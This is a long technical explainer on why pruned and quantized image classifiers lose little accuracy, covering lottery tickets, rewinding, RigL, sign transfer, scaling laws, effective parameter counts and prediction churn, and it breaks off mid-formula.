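A local argument applies less well the farther compression moves the weights. If the weights follow a bell curve, 8-bit rounding moves them by about 1% of the length of the weight vector, and 4-bit rounding by about 11%. Removing the smallest 90% of the weights moves them by about 75%. In the quadratic formula, the increase in loss grows with the square of the distance, so this pruning would raise the loss more than 5,000 times as much as 8-bit rounding in the same direction.

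A large change to the weights doesn't necessarily ruin a network. In the small network of Maddox and colleagues, moving the weights along the flattest directions by half the length of the weight vector did no harm. But pruning can't keep to such directions unless the remaining weights can also change. The quadratic estimate of Le Cun and colleagues broke down after about 30% of the weights were removed, and MobileNet's accuracy fell to chance at 80% sparsity without any repair.

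Flat directions are therefore a good explanation for the small losses at 8 bits, and probably for the first, nearly level part of the pruning curve. They are a much weaker explanation for the ResNet-50 that lost only 0.29 points at 90% sparsity. That network trained for 500 epochs while its mask kept changing, and it didn't start from a trained dense network. The curvature around a dense solution doesn't imply that a good sparse solution exists so far from it, or that training can reach one.

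## The explanation that extra weights are needed for training, not for the finished classifier

A sparse network can often represent a good solution that gradient descent fails to find if the network is sparse from the start. Training a larger network first, or letting the sparse network change which weights it uses, usually gives a better result. This explains much of why removing individual weights loses so little accuracy on ImageNet. It explains much less about removing whole channels, and almost nothing about why rounding a trained network loses so little accuracy.

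### Representing a solution and reaching it

Small networks can represent accurate classifiers. The ResNet-50 that Kuznedelev and colleagues trained with a tenth of its weights came within 0.29 points of the dense network's accuracy. But training a small network may not find weights that work this well.

A network with one hidden unit can be large enough to represent a function but still fail to learn it. Suppose it computes $f(x) = a\max(0, wx)$ and should learn $\max(0, x)$. Setting both weights to 1 solves the task exactly. But if $w$ starts out negative, the unit outputs zero for every positive $x$. Positive examples then produce no gradient, and negative examples only push the output towards zero. With small steps, training therefore can't succeed when $w$ starts out negative, which happens in half of all random starts.

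If the network adds up ten such units, it gets stuck in this way only when all ten start with a negative $w$, which happens once in 1,024 random starts. One unit is enough to represent the solution, so the other nine are useful only for training.

### Lottery tickets

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, looked for sparse networks that can train well on their own. Their procedure has five steps:

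1. Give a dense network random starting weights and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the smallest weights, typically 20% of those that remain.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in the copy.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is sparse enough, then train it once more with the final mask.

Ten rounds of pruning leave 10.7% of the weights, and fifteen leave 3.5%. Frankle and Carbin call the sparse network a winning ticket if it matches the dense network's test accuracy without needing more training steps. They hypothesize that a dense network with random weights contains such a subnetwork.

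"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" reports results for pruned networks retrained from their original initial weights, which it calls winning tickets. On MNIST, a fully connected network with 266,000 weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner when pruned to 21% of its weights. Its accuracy was more than 0.3 points above the dense network's at 13.5% of the weights and fell back to the dense level at 3.6%. At 21%, the ticket learned 2.5 times as fast as a control with the same connections but new random initial weights, and was half a point more accurate, so the choice of connections alone didn't account for the result. On CIFAR-10, tickets from small convolutional networks beat the dense versions by up to 3.5 points.

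The surviving weights moved further during training than the other weights did, so they had not simply started close to their final values. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialized subnetwork, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks. They didn't test this conjecture, and their procedure can't establish it because finding a ticket requires training the dense network first.

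Tickets also worked less reliably in deeper networks. At the usual learning rate (the size of each training step), tickets from VGG-19 did no better than the same masks with new random weights. Raising the rate slowly over the first 10,000 steps fixed this for VGG-19, but it helped in a small ResNet only when the peak rate was lower.

### Restarting from random weights

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, tested whether the values of the surviving weights matter. They pruned trained networks, replaced the remaining weights with new random ones, and trained again. In one version, they trained for as many epochs as the dense network had. In a longer version, they used about as much computation as dense training, with at most twice the epochs on ImageNet. The percentages in the table refer to weights in convolutional layers.

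| Network and dataset | Removed | Dense | Pruned and fine-tuned | Random restart, same epochs | Random restart, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | Whole filters | 73.31% | 72.29% | 72.55% | 72.91% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 95% of weights | 93.50% | 93.34% | 93.21% | 93.63% |
| PreResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 95% of weights | 95.04% | 92.35% | 91.23% | 91.55% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 30% of weights | 76.15% | 76.06% | 74.77% | 75.70% |
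| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 60% of weights | 76.15% | 76.09% | 73.69% | 74.91% |

When pruning removed whole filters, the smaller network did at least as well when trained from random weights as when it kept its learned weights. This is direct evidence against the explanation for this kind of pruning. Training the large network was still sometimes useful for deciding how wide each layer should be. A VGG network with layer widths chosen by pruning needed only a fifth as many parameters as a uniformly narrowed one to reach the same accuracy when both were trained from scratch. Some of these widths also worked well on another dataset. In ResNets, pruning removed a similar share of every stage, so the chosen widths brought little benefit.

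Fine-tuning did better than retraining, however, when individual weights were removed from an ImageNet classifier. With 60% of the weights removed, fine-tuning lost 0.06 points of accuracy, while the longer retraining from new random weights lost 1.24. The sparse network could therefore keep nearly all of the original accuracy, but retraining didn't reach a solution that good.

Liu and colleagues traced their disagreement with Frankle and Carbin on CIFAR-10 to the learning rate. They removed 80% of a ResNet-50's weights, then trained the remaining weights from either their original starting values or new random ones. At a learning rate of 0.01, accuracy was 90.92% with the original values and 89.71% with the random ones. At 0.1, the scores were 91.83% and 91.69%, a difference within the noise. The original values therefore helped only at the lower rate, where both networks were less accurate.

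Gale and colleagues ran both experiments with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, at sparsities from 50% to 98%. They took the masks from their gradual pruning runs and trained again, either from the original starting weights or from new random ones. Doubling the number of training steps helped the random restarts, but neither kind of restart matched the networks pruned during training, and the gap grew with sparsity. So neither the original lottery ticket result nor the claim that the mask alone is enough holds for this network on ImageNet.

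### Resetting to an early point in training

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, fixed the problem by resetting the surviving weights to their values after a little training, instead of their initial values. This is called rewinding.

To find out how early was early enough, they copied a network at step $k$ and finished training both copies with the images in different orders. They then mixed the two sets of final weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$, in varying proportions and measured the error $E$. The barrier between the copies is

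$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} E\big(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha) W_2\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E(W_1) + E(W_2)\big)$$

If the barrier between two solutions is close to zero, they are linearly mode connected, meaning that every network on the straight line between them is about as good as the two at the ends. Frankle and colleagues called a network stable at step $k$ if the barrier was below 2 percentage points.

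Two perfect solutions can easily have a barrier between them. Suppose that, in a two-unit version of the earlier network, one solution uses only the first unit and the other uses only the second. Halfway between them, all four weights are 0.5. Each unit then contributes $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ of the input, so the network outputs half of the correct value.

The MNIST network was stable from the start, but the larger networks were not, and mixing their copies gave networks that did no better than guessing. The dense ResNet-50 became stable at epoch 18, a fifth of the way through training, compared with epoch 5 when the mask was applied.

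When Frankle and colleagues trained the pruned ResNet-50 from its original starting weights, it scored 73.7%, 2.4 points below the dense network. New random weights gave 73.4% and a random mask gave 73.1%, so neither the mask nor the starting values had much effect. When they instead reset the weights to their values from about epoch 5, the sparse network matched the dense one. Networks with random masks or random weights never did so at this sparsity, however late the reset. The sparse network became stable and matched the dense network's accuracy at about the same reset point, although this doesn't prove that one causes the other.

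Rewinding changes the original hypothesis because, on ImageNet, the trainable sparse network isn't present in the random starting weights and appears only after the dense network has trained for a while. The mask also comes from a complete dense training run. The extra weights therefore help get training started and identify which weights to keep.

When fewer weights are pruned, neither is necessary. On CIFAR-10, random masks worked when more than 16.8% of VGG-16's weights remained. Between 16.8% and 1.2%, only masks found by pruning worked, and below 1.2% none did. For a small ResNet, the corresponding limits were 80% and 13.4%.

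### What the mask carries, and how much each round can remove

Applying a mask confines the network to a slice of weight space where the removed weights are zero. In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue that with a good mask, this slice passes through the region of accurate networks around the previous solution. At higher sparsities, they found no barrier between the networks from successive rounds as long as both matched the dense network's accuracy, but a barrier appeared when one did not.

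The mask only indicates where to search for an accurate solution, so training must still reach one from the rewound weights. Paul and colleagues shifted these weights in random directions, by as much as the next mask would have shifted them. Whenever pruning could find an accurate sparse network, training also returned to the same region after the random shift. A network rewound to a late enough point can evidently recover from losing more weights.

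Pruning in small steps can reach solutions far from the dense network. On ImageNet, error stayed low along the straight line between the weights of each accurate network and the next. But it rose along the line between the earliest network and the sparsest, so the region of good solutions must bend.

To estimate how many weights one round can remove, Paul and colleagues treated the loss as a quadratic bowl and the mask as a random slice. Suppose pruning moves the weights a distance $R$, and an increase of $\varepsilon$ in the loss is acceptable. With a little algebra, their formula for the number of weights that must remain becomes

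$$d^* = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + 2\varepsilon/R^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. This is the effective dimensionality of Maddox and colleagues with $z = 2\varepsilon/R^2$, so the number of weights a round must keep is roughly the number of steep directions.

For example, a network with 100 weights might have curvature $100z$ in ten directions and $z/9$ in the other ninety. The first ten directions contribute 9.9 to the sum and the other ninety contribute 9, so about 19 weights must remain and one round can remove 81%. If the curvature in those ninety directions rises to $4z$, about 82 weights must remain and the round can remove only 18%.

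The formula accurately predicted when random pruning would fail. Magnitude pruning could remove slightly more weights, because small weights tended to lie in flatter directions of the loss. The loss became steeper as networks got sparser, so the fraction of weights that could be safely removed shrank from round to round.

Retraining also has to produce new small weights for the next cut. Both rewinding and keeping the trained weights while repeating the full learning rate schedule did this. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate produced fewer small weights and began to fail at lower sparsities. With rewinding, Paul and colleagues removed about 90% of a ResNet-50's weights without losing accuracy on ImageNet. Flat directions limit how much each cut can remove, and further training makes the next cut possible.

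### Masks that move during training

*Rigging the Lottery* introduces RigL, which, unlike the lottery-ticket method, doesn't need a dense network to find the mask. RigL starts with a random sparse network and, every 100 steps, removes some small weights and adds missing ones that have large gradients. The new weights start at zero, so adding them doesn't change the output. The table shows the top-1 accuracy of sparse ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, where the dense network reaches 76.8%. In both the fixed-mask and moving-mask networks, all layers except the first have the same sparsity.

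| Method | Training length | 80% sparse | 90% sparse | 95% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mask, fixed | Standard | 70.6% | 65.8% | 59.5% |
| Mask chosen by gradients before training, fixed | Standard | 72.0% | 67.2% | 57.8% |
| Small dense network with as many weights | Standard | 72.1% | 68.9% | – |
| Moving mask, new weights chosen at random | Standard | 72.9% | 69.6% | 64.4% |
| Moving mask, RigL | Standard | 74.6% | 72.0% | 67.5% |
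| Moving mask, RigL | Five times standard | 76.6% | 75.7% | 73.1% |
| Gradual pruning (Gale and colleagues) | 1.5 times standard | 76.5% | 75.2% | 72.7% |

At 95% sparsity, letting the mask change during training raised accuracy by 8 points with the same number of weights and training steps. Training five times as long added another 5.6 points, which is consistent with sparse networks generally learning slowly. The final accuracy was slightly higher than with gradual pruning, but still 3.7 points below that of the dense network.

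These results could mean that the fixed network was hard to train or that its random mask couldn't represent a better solution. A further experiment, apparently at 80% sparsity, tested this by training the network from its original starting weights with RigL's final mask held fixed. RigL had already reached about 74.6% accuracy with this mask, so the mask can represent a solution that good. Yet training reached only 70.8%, hardly better than with a fixed random mask. Most of the benefit of a moving mask therefore seems to come from changing it during training, and little from the final pattern.

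The loss along paths between two sparse solutions, one trained with a fixed mask and one produced by pruning, shows why letting the mask change during training helps. When limited to the weights the sparse networks used, a search for a curved path between the two found only paths with a high loss barrier. When the search could use all of the dense network's weights, it found a path along which the loss fell almost steadily from the fixed-mask solution to the pruned one. Training the fixed-mask network further didn't get it out of its poor solution, but switching to RigL did.

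So the extra weights in this explanation are better understood as candidates. Training needs a large set of weights to choose from, but the network doesn't have to be large at any one moment. In a standard run, RigL changes the mask 250 times, replacing up to 30% of the active weights each time, a share that gradually falls to zero. The replacements could add up to about 38 times the number of active weights, though many may return to the same positions. RigL also briefly computes gradients for all the missing weights at each change.

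### Signs

Some of the information that training needs may be as simple as the signs of the weights. In *Find a Winning Sign*, Oh, Baik and Lee (2025) kept a pruned network's mask and the sign of each remaining weight, but drew new random sizes for the weights. On CIFAR-100, this did no better than keeping the mask alone. It worked when they also kept the trained scales and shifts of the normalization layers, which depend much more on size than on sign.

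They then changed the pruning procedure so that the normalization values could be discarded. At every training step, the network used a random mixture of the current and starting normalization values, which made it less dependent on the trained ones. They transferred only the resulting mask and signs to a new, randomly initialized network and trained it normally.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet (dense: 75.26%) | 27% of weights left | 14% of weights left |
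|---|---|---|
| Random sizes, signs from ordinary pruning | 73.20% | 71.94% |
| Random sizes, signs from the modified procedure | 74.65% | 73.65% |
| Ordinary pruned network, trained weights kept | 75.11% | 74.58% |

A lucky start thus doesn't require particular weight values. The mask and the sign of each remaining weight are enough to recover most of the dense network's accuracy on ImageNet. In the one-unit network, too, whether training could succeed depended on the sign of $w$, not its exact size.

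Weights can change sign during training, but this seems to be difficult in sparse networks. Oh and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Advait Gadhikar and Rebekka Burkholz, who found that resetting a pruned network to its starting weights loses useful signs, which are then hard to relearn because pruning has reduced the network's capacity. In their own ImageNet experiments, Oh and colleagues trained the dense networks for 20 epochs before first pruning them. Their method makes the result of the search transferable, but the search itself still uses a large network.

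### What would refute the explanation

This explanation would be refuted if a sparse network with a fixed random mask and random starting weights, given comparable training, matched the accuracy of a pruned network at the same sparsity. This has already happened for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at moderate sparsity. Liu and colleagues found a similar result for networks with whole channels removed, which they trained from new random weights. In both cases the small network was evidently large enough to train on its own, so the extra weights weren't needed even for training.

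For individual weights on ImageNet, attempts to do this have fallen short. Choosing the mask more carefully before training hasn't solved the problem. At 95% sparsity, the gradient-based choice in the table did worse than a random one. More recent results are similar, although they come from other settings. In *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026), which studies training while choosing which images to label, three ways of picking a mask before training fell moderately short of the dense network, but RigL beat it when there were enough labels. *Heterogeneous Connectivity in Sparse Networks* (2026) found that fixed masks giving some neurons many more incoming connections than others didn't improve accuracy. At 90% sparsity, RigL arrived at a similar spread of connections from every starting pattern, and it did best when it started with that spread.

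The remaining doubt is whether longer training would close the gap. Gale and colleagues only doubled the training time, and sparse networks can keep improving for much longer than that. Training fixed-mask ResNet-50s for 500 or 1,000 epochs, with a learning rate tuned for them, would be a harder test. Extra time probably wouldn't close the whole gap, because of the barriers around the fixed-mask solutions.

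The explanation also assumes that the small network can represent a good solution, which can't be true at every sparsity. Frankle and colleagues found that no form of rewinding they tested rescued VGG-16 with less than 1.2% of its weights. At some point a network probably has too few weights for better training to compensate.

### Quantization

This explanation can't directly explain why rounding loses so little accuracy, because rounding keeps every weight. A similar claim, that training needs more precision than the finished network does, is easier to defend. Quantization-aware training keeps a full-precision copy of every weight because a single update is usually too small to reach the next grid value. The extra bits let these small changes add up during training.

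This helps explain why low-bit networks can be accurate when trained with the rounding in place, but not why PyTorch's ResNet-50 loses only 0.21 points when rounded to 8 bits after ordinary training. Flatness explains the second result better, and it can also be used to choose the number of bits. Savarese (2025), in *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning*, adds random noise to each weight during training, learns how much noise the weight tolerates before the loss rises, and gives fewer bits to weights that tolerate more.

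If anything, extra weights make the finished classifier easier to quantize, since large networks lose less accuracy than small ones at low precision.

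## The explanation that accuracy depends only weakly on size

Large dense classifiers are more accurate than small ones, but often not by much. Removing most of the weights might therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, even if every weight contributed to it. This explains part of the small loss, but it predicts larger losses than good pruning actually causes, and it doesn't explain why accuracy depends so little on size.

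### What a small exponent would predict

Suppose that error falls as a power of the number of weights $N$, apart from a part $E$ that no number of weights could remove:

$$\text{error} = E + a N^{-b}$$

Cutting the number of weights tenfold multiplies the reducible part of the error by $10^b$. For example, this factor is about 1.26 if $b$ is 0.1 and about 2 if $b$ is 0.3. A classifier with 76% accuracy has an error of 24%. If all of that error is reducible, accuracy falls to 69.8% with the smaller exponent and to 52.1% with the larger. If half of it comes from ambiguous or wrong labels that no network could get right, accuracy falls by only 3.1 points with the smaller exponent.

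Dense networks have exponents of about this size. DeiT-B has 3.9 times as many weights as DeiT-S and scores 81.80% compared with 79.85%, which implies an exponent of 0.07 if we count all the error as reducible. In *Rigging the Lottery*, shrinking a dense ResNet-50 to a tenth of its weights lowered accuracy from 76.8% to 68.9%, which implies an exponent of 0.13.

Pruning loses much less accuracy than a weak dependence on size would predict. Gale and colleagues lost 1.53 points at 90% sparsity, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.03, and Kuznedelev and colleagues brought the exponent below 0.01 with long training runs. Weak dependence on size makes a loss of eight points unsurprising, but a loss of one point needs a further explanation.

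### A formula for the error of pruned networks

Rosenfeld, Frankle and colleagues (2021), in *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales*, looked for a formula that covers the whole pruning curve. They pruned each network in rounds of 20%, rewinding the remaining weights to epoch 10 each time, until it was close to guessing. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the error had three regions. It stayed near the dense network's error, then rose as a power of the density, and finally levelled off at a high value. Their formula joins the three regions smoothly:

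$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{np}\left[\frac{d^2 + q^2}{d^2 + p^2}\right]^{\gamma/2}, \qquad q = p\,(\epsilon^{\uparrow}/\epsilon_{np})^{1/\gamma}$$

Here $d$ is the density, $\epsilon_{np}$ is the error of the dense network, and $\epsilon^{\uparrow}$ is the error at which the curve levels off. As the density falls, the flat region ends at about $q$ and the saturated region begins at about $p$. The exponent $\gamma$ sets the slope between them. When $d$ is large, the bracket is close to 1 and the error stays at $\epsilon_{np}$. In the middle region, the formula reduces to the power law $\epsilon^{\uparrow}(p/d)^{\gamma}$.

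With made-up values of 8% for the dense error, 80% for the upper limit, 0.5 for $\gamma$ and 0.001 for $p$, the formula gives these errors:

| Weights left | 100% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 8.0% | 8.1% | 8.5% | 9.5% | 25.3% | 67.3% | 79.8% |

The exponent here is 0.5, which is not small, yet removing 90% of the weights loses only 1.5 points. The next tenfold cut multiplies the error by 2.7. A small loss at 90% sparsity therefore requires a flat region that reaches down to about a tenth of the weights, not a small exponent, and a power law alone has no such region.

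Rosenfeld and his co-workers then asked how the curve changes with the shape of the network. They found that networks of very different depth $l$, width $w$ and density $d$ have the same error if they share the same value of

$$m^* = l^{\phi}\, w^{\psi}\, d$$

except when they are nearly dense. Replacing $d$ by $m^*$ in the formula, and rescaling $p$ to match, gives a single law for the whole family of networks, with five fitted constants. The law also needs the measured error of each dense network. The number of training images enters only through that error.

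This quantity differs from the number of weights, which for a ResNet is proportional to $l w^2 d$. If $\psi$ were 1, a network twice as wide and half as dense would have the same error but twice as many weights. Rosenfeld and colleagues used this to find the smallest network with a given error. That network is made by pruning a somewhat larger dense network beyond the flat region until its error rises to the target. Starting from a network that is too large leaves more weights than necessary.

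They fitted the law to 4,301 pruned networks on CIFAR-10, with depths of up to 98 layers and a 64-fold range of widths, and to 274 on ImageNet, all 50 layers deep. The average relative deviation was below 2%, and its standard deviation was below 6%. Three CIFAR-10 runs that differed only in their seeds varied by 3.4%, so much of the deviation may be noise.

A deviation of 6% is impressive for a formula with five constants, but it is too coarse to predict losses of one point. For a ResNet-50 with 24% error, 6% of that error is 1.4 points. The formula also treats the first region as flat, although error there often dips slightly below that of the dense network. On ImageNet, these dips prevented Rosenfeld and colleagues from using small networks to predict the error of large ones, although this worked on CIFAR-10.

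How far a network can be compressed before its accuracy falls much depends on the method as well as the network. When half of the large DINOv3 model's weights were removed, the method in *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic* beat the next-best method by 41.2% on ImageNet.

### Small dense networks and large pruned ones

If accuracy depended only on the number of weights, a large network pruned to a million weights would score the same as a dense network built with a million. Zhu and Gupta (2017) tested this on MobileNet in *To prune, or not to prune*. They narrowed every layer to get smaller dense versions and gradually pruned the full-width version, including its last layer. The sizes in the table assume 32-bit weights and include the space needed to store the positions of the remaining weights.

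| MobileNet version | Weights, in millions | Size in MB | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full width, dense | 4.21 | 16.8 | 70.6% |
| Three-quarter width, dense | 2.57 | 10.28 | 68.4% |
| Full width, 50% sparse | 2.13 | 9.04 | 69.5% |
| Half width, dense | 1.32 | 5.28 | 63.7% |
| Full width, 75% sparse | 1.09 | 4.88 | 67.7% |
| Quarter width, dense | 0.46 | 1.84 | 50.6% |
| Full width, 90% sparse | 0.46 | 2.07 | 61.8% |
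| Full width, 95% sparse | 0.25 | 1.13 | 53.6% |

With 0.46 million weights, the pruned network is 11.2 points more accurate than the dense one. (The paper's text gives 10.2, which doesn't match its table.) Even with the positions of its remaining weights stored, the 95% sparse network is more accurate than the quarter-width one and has a smaller file. The advantage would shrink with 8-bit weights, because the positions would then take up a larger share of the file. The pruned networks may also have had more training in total, as they started from the full-width network.

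MobileNet's exponent also changes as the network shrinks. The implied exponent is 0.15 from full to three-quarter width and 0.29 from half to quarter width, so each further cut lowers accuracy more than the one before.

Longer training makes small dense versions of ResNet-50 more accurate, but they remain less accurate than sparse networks with the same number of weights. In *Rigging the Lottery*, training five times as long raised the small dense network's accuracy from 72.1% to 73.9% at a fifth of the weights, and from 68.9% to 71.3% at a tenth. Sparse networks trained with RigL for the same longer time reached 76.6% and 75.7%.

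Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, consider a shrunken ResNet-50 a weak baseline. Small convolutional networks used to need careful design to perform well, and dividing the size of a large one by ten doesn't produce a competitive network. Part of pruning's lead may therefore come from comparing pruned networks with a poorly chosen dense one.

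Comparisons with better architectures support this explanation. Blalock and colleagues compared published results for pruned networks with those for families of dense ones. Pruning often improved on the original architecture but rarely beat a better one, and it helped most when the original used its weights inefficiently. *Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity* (2020) reports that DenseNet-201, in which layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers directly, has 20 million weights and about the same ImageNet error as a 101-layer ResNet with more than 40 million.

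A smaller dense network is sometimes more accurate than a larger one. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Parameter Reduction Improves Vision Transformers*, removed 32.7% of the weights from ViT-B/16 without a pruning method, either by sharing weights between layers or by narrowing the parts of each block that process patches separately. When trained on ImageNet, both versions exceeded the full network's accuracy of 81.05%. Their accuracy also fell less towards the end of training, by 0.03 to 0.06 points from its peak, compared with 0.47 for the full network. At this size and with this training recipe, the extra third of the weights did not improve accuracy.

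### Effective parameter counts

To compare sparse networks with the strongest possible dense ones, Frantar and colleagues trained 112 vision transformers on a private Google collection of four billion images, so no network had to see the same image repeatedly. They measured loss instead of top-1 accuracy. Each level of sparsity acted like a constant multiplier on the number of nonzero weights, regardless of the amount of training data. A 75% sparse transformer performed like a dense one with 2.17 times as many nonzero weights. The multiplier was 1.60 at 50% sparsity and 2.63 at 87.5%.

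Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Scaling Laws*, extended the idea to quantization with the law

$$L = \frac{a}{(N \cdot \text{eff}(C))^b} + \frac{c}{D^d} + e$$

where $L$ is the loss, $D$ the amount of training data and $N$ the number of weights before any are removed. The factor $\text{eff}(C)$ states how much of an ordinary weight each weight is worth under compression $C$, and $N \cdot \text{eff}(C)$ is the effective parameter count. The other letters are fitted constants. A network with 100 million weights and a factor of 0.7 should thus reach the same loss as an uncompressed one with 70 million.

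They fitted this law only to language models similar to Meta's Llama and left open whether it applies to other architectures. *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (Panferov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) also used only Llama-style models, with 30 to 200 million weights. The 2025 laws have therefore not been tested directly on image classifiers.

The MobileNet results provide a rough check of the factors for pruning. Interpolating between the dense versions gives the size at which a dense MobileNet would match each pruned one. For instance, the 75% sparse network matches a dense one with about 2.3 million weights, or 55% of the full size. In the table, a factor of 1 means as good as the uncompressed network.

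| Compression | Language models (2025) | Vision transformers (2023) | MobileNet (interpolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% sparse | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 75% sparse | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 87.5% sparse | – | 0.33 | – |
| 90% sparse | – | – | 0.26 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.92 | – | – |
| 2-bit weights | 0.70 | – | – |
| 1-bit weights | 0.47 | – | – |
| W8A8 | 0.86 | – | – |
| W4A4 | 0.75 | – | – |
| W2A2 | 0.29 | – | – |

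The pruning factors for MobileNet and the vision transformers are surprisingly similar, although the models differ in architecture, dataset and measure of performance. One set of MobileNets is limited evidence, but it suggests that these factors are not specific to transformers. The quantization factors also fit the earlier results qualitatively. At a quarter of the 16-bit size, 4-bit weights preserve more accuracy than 75% sparsity, and reducing both weights and activations to 2 bits does far more damage than reducing the weights alone.

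Panferov and colleagues can predict the factor without training a network. They compress random numbers drawn from a bell curve, measure the squared error relative to the numbers' variance, and convert it into a factor with a curve fitted once for each type of compression. They also found that the factors of combined methods multiply, except at around 2 bits. With the values in the table, 4-bit weights at 50% sparsity would have a factor of 0.92 × 0.87 = 0.80.

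Effective counts and a weak dependence on size together predict much smaller losses than either does alone. With an exponent of 0.13, cutting a ResNet-50's weights to a quarter would raise its error from 23.2% to 27.8%. If the sparse network performs like a dense one with 54% of the original weights, the error would rise only to 25.1%. Even this overestimates the loss, since Gale and colleagues lost only 0.17 points at 80% sparsity. The reason may be that a dense ResNet-50 soon overfits on ImageNet's 1.28 million images and so can't make full use of its size.

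### The training recipe

Accuracy also looks insensitive to size because other factors affect it so much. Published dense ResNet-50s have the same number of weights, but their accuracies differ by nearly five points. The dense network in *You are caught stealing my winning lottery ticket!* (2021) scores 75.96%, PyTorch's simple recipe gives 76.13%, and *Rigging the Lottery* reaches 76.8% with slightly softened labels and 100 epochs of training. Kuznedelev and colleagues reached 78.78%, and PyTorch's newer recipe reaches 80.86%.

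Error is lower by a factor of 1.25 with the better of PyTorch's two recipes. If error scales as the number of weights to the power −0.1, the same improvement would take about nine times as many weights.

The effect of training can be even larger for transformers. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) reports a median ImageNet accuracy of 58.5% for a ViT-S with 22 million weights. DeiT-S, whose layers have the same width, scores 79.85%, and most of that gap must come from training.

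### Similar paths in prediction space

Mao and colleagues were interested in what networks learn on the way to their final accuracy. They described each network by the probabilities it gives to every class for every image, which makes networks of any size or design comparable. The distance between networks $u$ and $v$ on $N$ images is

$$d_B(u, v) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\log\sum_{c}\sqrt{p_u^n(c)\,p_v^n(c)}$$

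where $p_u^n(c)$ is the probability that network $u$ gives to class $c$ for image $n$. The distance is zero if the two networks always give the same probabilities. Training starts near "ignorance", where every class gets the same probability, and moves towards "truth", where the correct class gets all of it.

They trained 2,296 combinations of architecture, size, training method and seed on CIFAR-10 and saved each network about 70 times during training. In principle the predictions could vary in 450,000 dimensions, but three captured 76% of the structure in the distances between the 151,407 saved networks, and fifty captured 98%. For a smaller set of ResNet-18s, ResNet-50s and ViT-S networks on ImageNet, three dimensions captured 84%.

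A large ResNet followed nearly the same path as a small one but got further along it in the same number of training steps. Architecture changed the path more than size or training method did, especially on test images. Mao and colleagues suggest that all these networks fit the same easy images first and the same difficult ones last.

If that is right, accuracy may depend only weakly on size because a smaller network stops earlier on a shared path, after it has learned most of the easy images, and misses mainly some of the difficult ones. Mao and colleagues speculate that better training could let small networks match large ones. But they list no pruned networks among those they trained, and networks whose points are close together in three dimensions can still disagree on many individual images.

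### Why size might matter so little

The scaling laws describe how error changes with size, but their exponents come from fitting curves to measurements. Saying that pruning reduces accuracy only slightly because the exponent is small mostly restates those measurements, unless something else explains the exponent.

One possible reason is that size isn't what limits accuracy. An earlier law for dense networks, which Rosenfeld and colleagues quote for comparison, adds up separate contributions to the error:

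$$\tilde\epsilon = a n^{-\alpha} + b m^{-\beta} + c_\infty$$

where $n$ is the number of training images and $m$ the number of weights. Suppose a shortage of images contributes 15 points of error and a shortage of weights contributes 5, with $\beta$ at 0.3. A tenfold cut in weights doubles only the 5, so the total rises from 20 to 25 points. Someone who fitted a single power law to these totals would find an exponent of 0.1, although the underlying one is three times as large.

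Rosenfeld (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, tested whether network size is the main limit on accuracy. A teacher network trained on one part of CIFAR-10 labelled the images in another part, and student networks of seven sizes learned from those labels. The four largest students were big enough to copy the teacher exactly, and the three smallest generally weren't. If size were the main limit, error should have kept falling until the students were as large as the teacher. Error levelled off sooner, so what remained must have come mainly from limited data or imperfect training.

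The pruning formula also implies that a network limited by its data can lose more weights before pruning becomes the main source of error. Training on fewer images raises the dense error $\epsilon_{np}$, which lowers $q$ and extends the flat region to lower densities. In the made-up example, raising the dense error from 8% to 16% moves the end of the flat region from 10% of the weights to 2.5%.

This explanation is incomplete, because the law for dense networks fits pruned ones poorly. Rosenfeld and colleagues adapted it to density and found that it had the wrong shape where the flat region ends, but they did not establish why. A shortage of data may explain why the curves for pruned networks and smaller dense networks are both shallow, but not why they differ.

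## The explanation that top-1 accuracy hides what compression changes

A compressed classifier can keep its top-1 accuracy while predicting a different class for several photographs in every hundred, because new mistakes and new correct answers nearly cancel. Much of this change is no larger than the difference between two dense networks trained from different seeds. Heavy pruning has a larger effect and lowers accuracy more on some classes than on others. But these changes can't fully explain why compressed networks lose so little accuracy, because a network with a tenth of its weights that scores 72.6% still predicts the labelled class for 72.6% of the images.

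### How gains cancel losses

The margin of a prediction is the probability of the leading class minus that of the runner-up. Small shifts in the probabilities can change the leading class only when the margin is small. In a typical example from *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026), a ResNet-50 gave one photograph a probability of 0.14 for golden retriever and 0.12 for cocker spaniel. After rounding to 8 bits, the model gave 0.12 for golden retriever and 0.16 for cocker spaniel.

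Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, proved a general version of this. Two networks can predict different classes for an image only if

$$\sum_c |p_c - p'_c| > \min(\gamma, \gamma')$$

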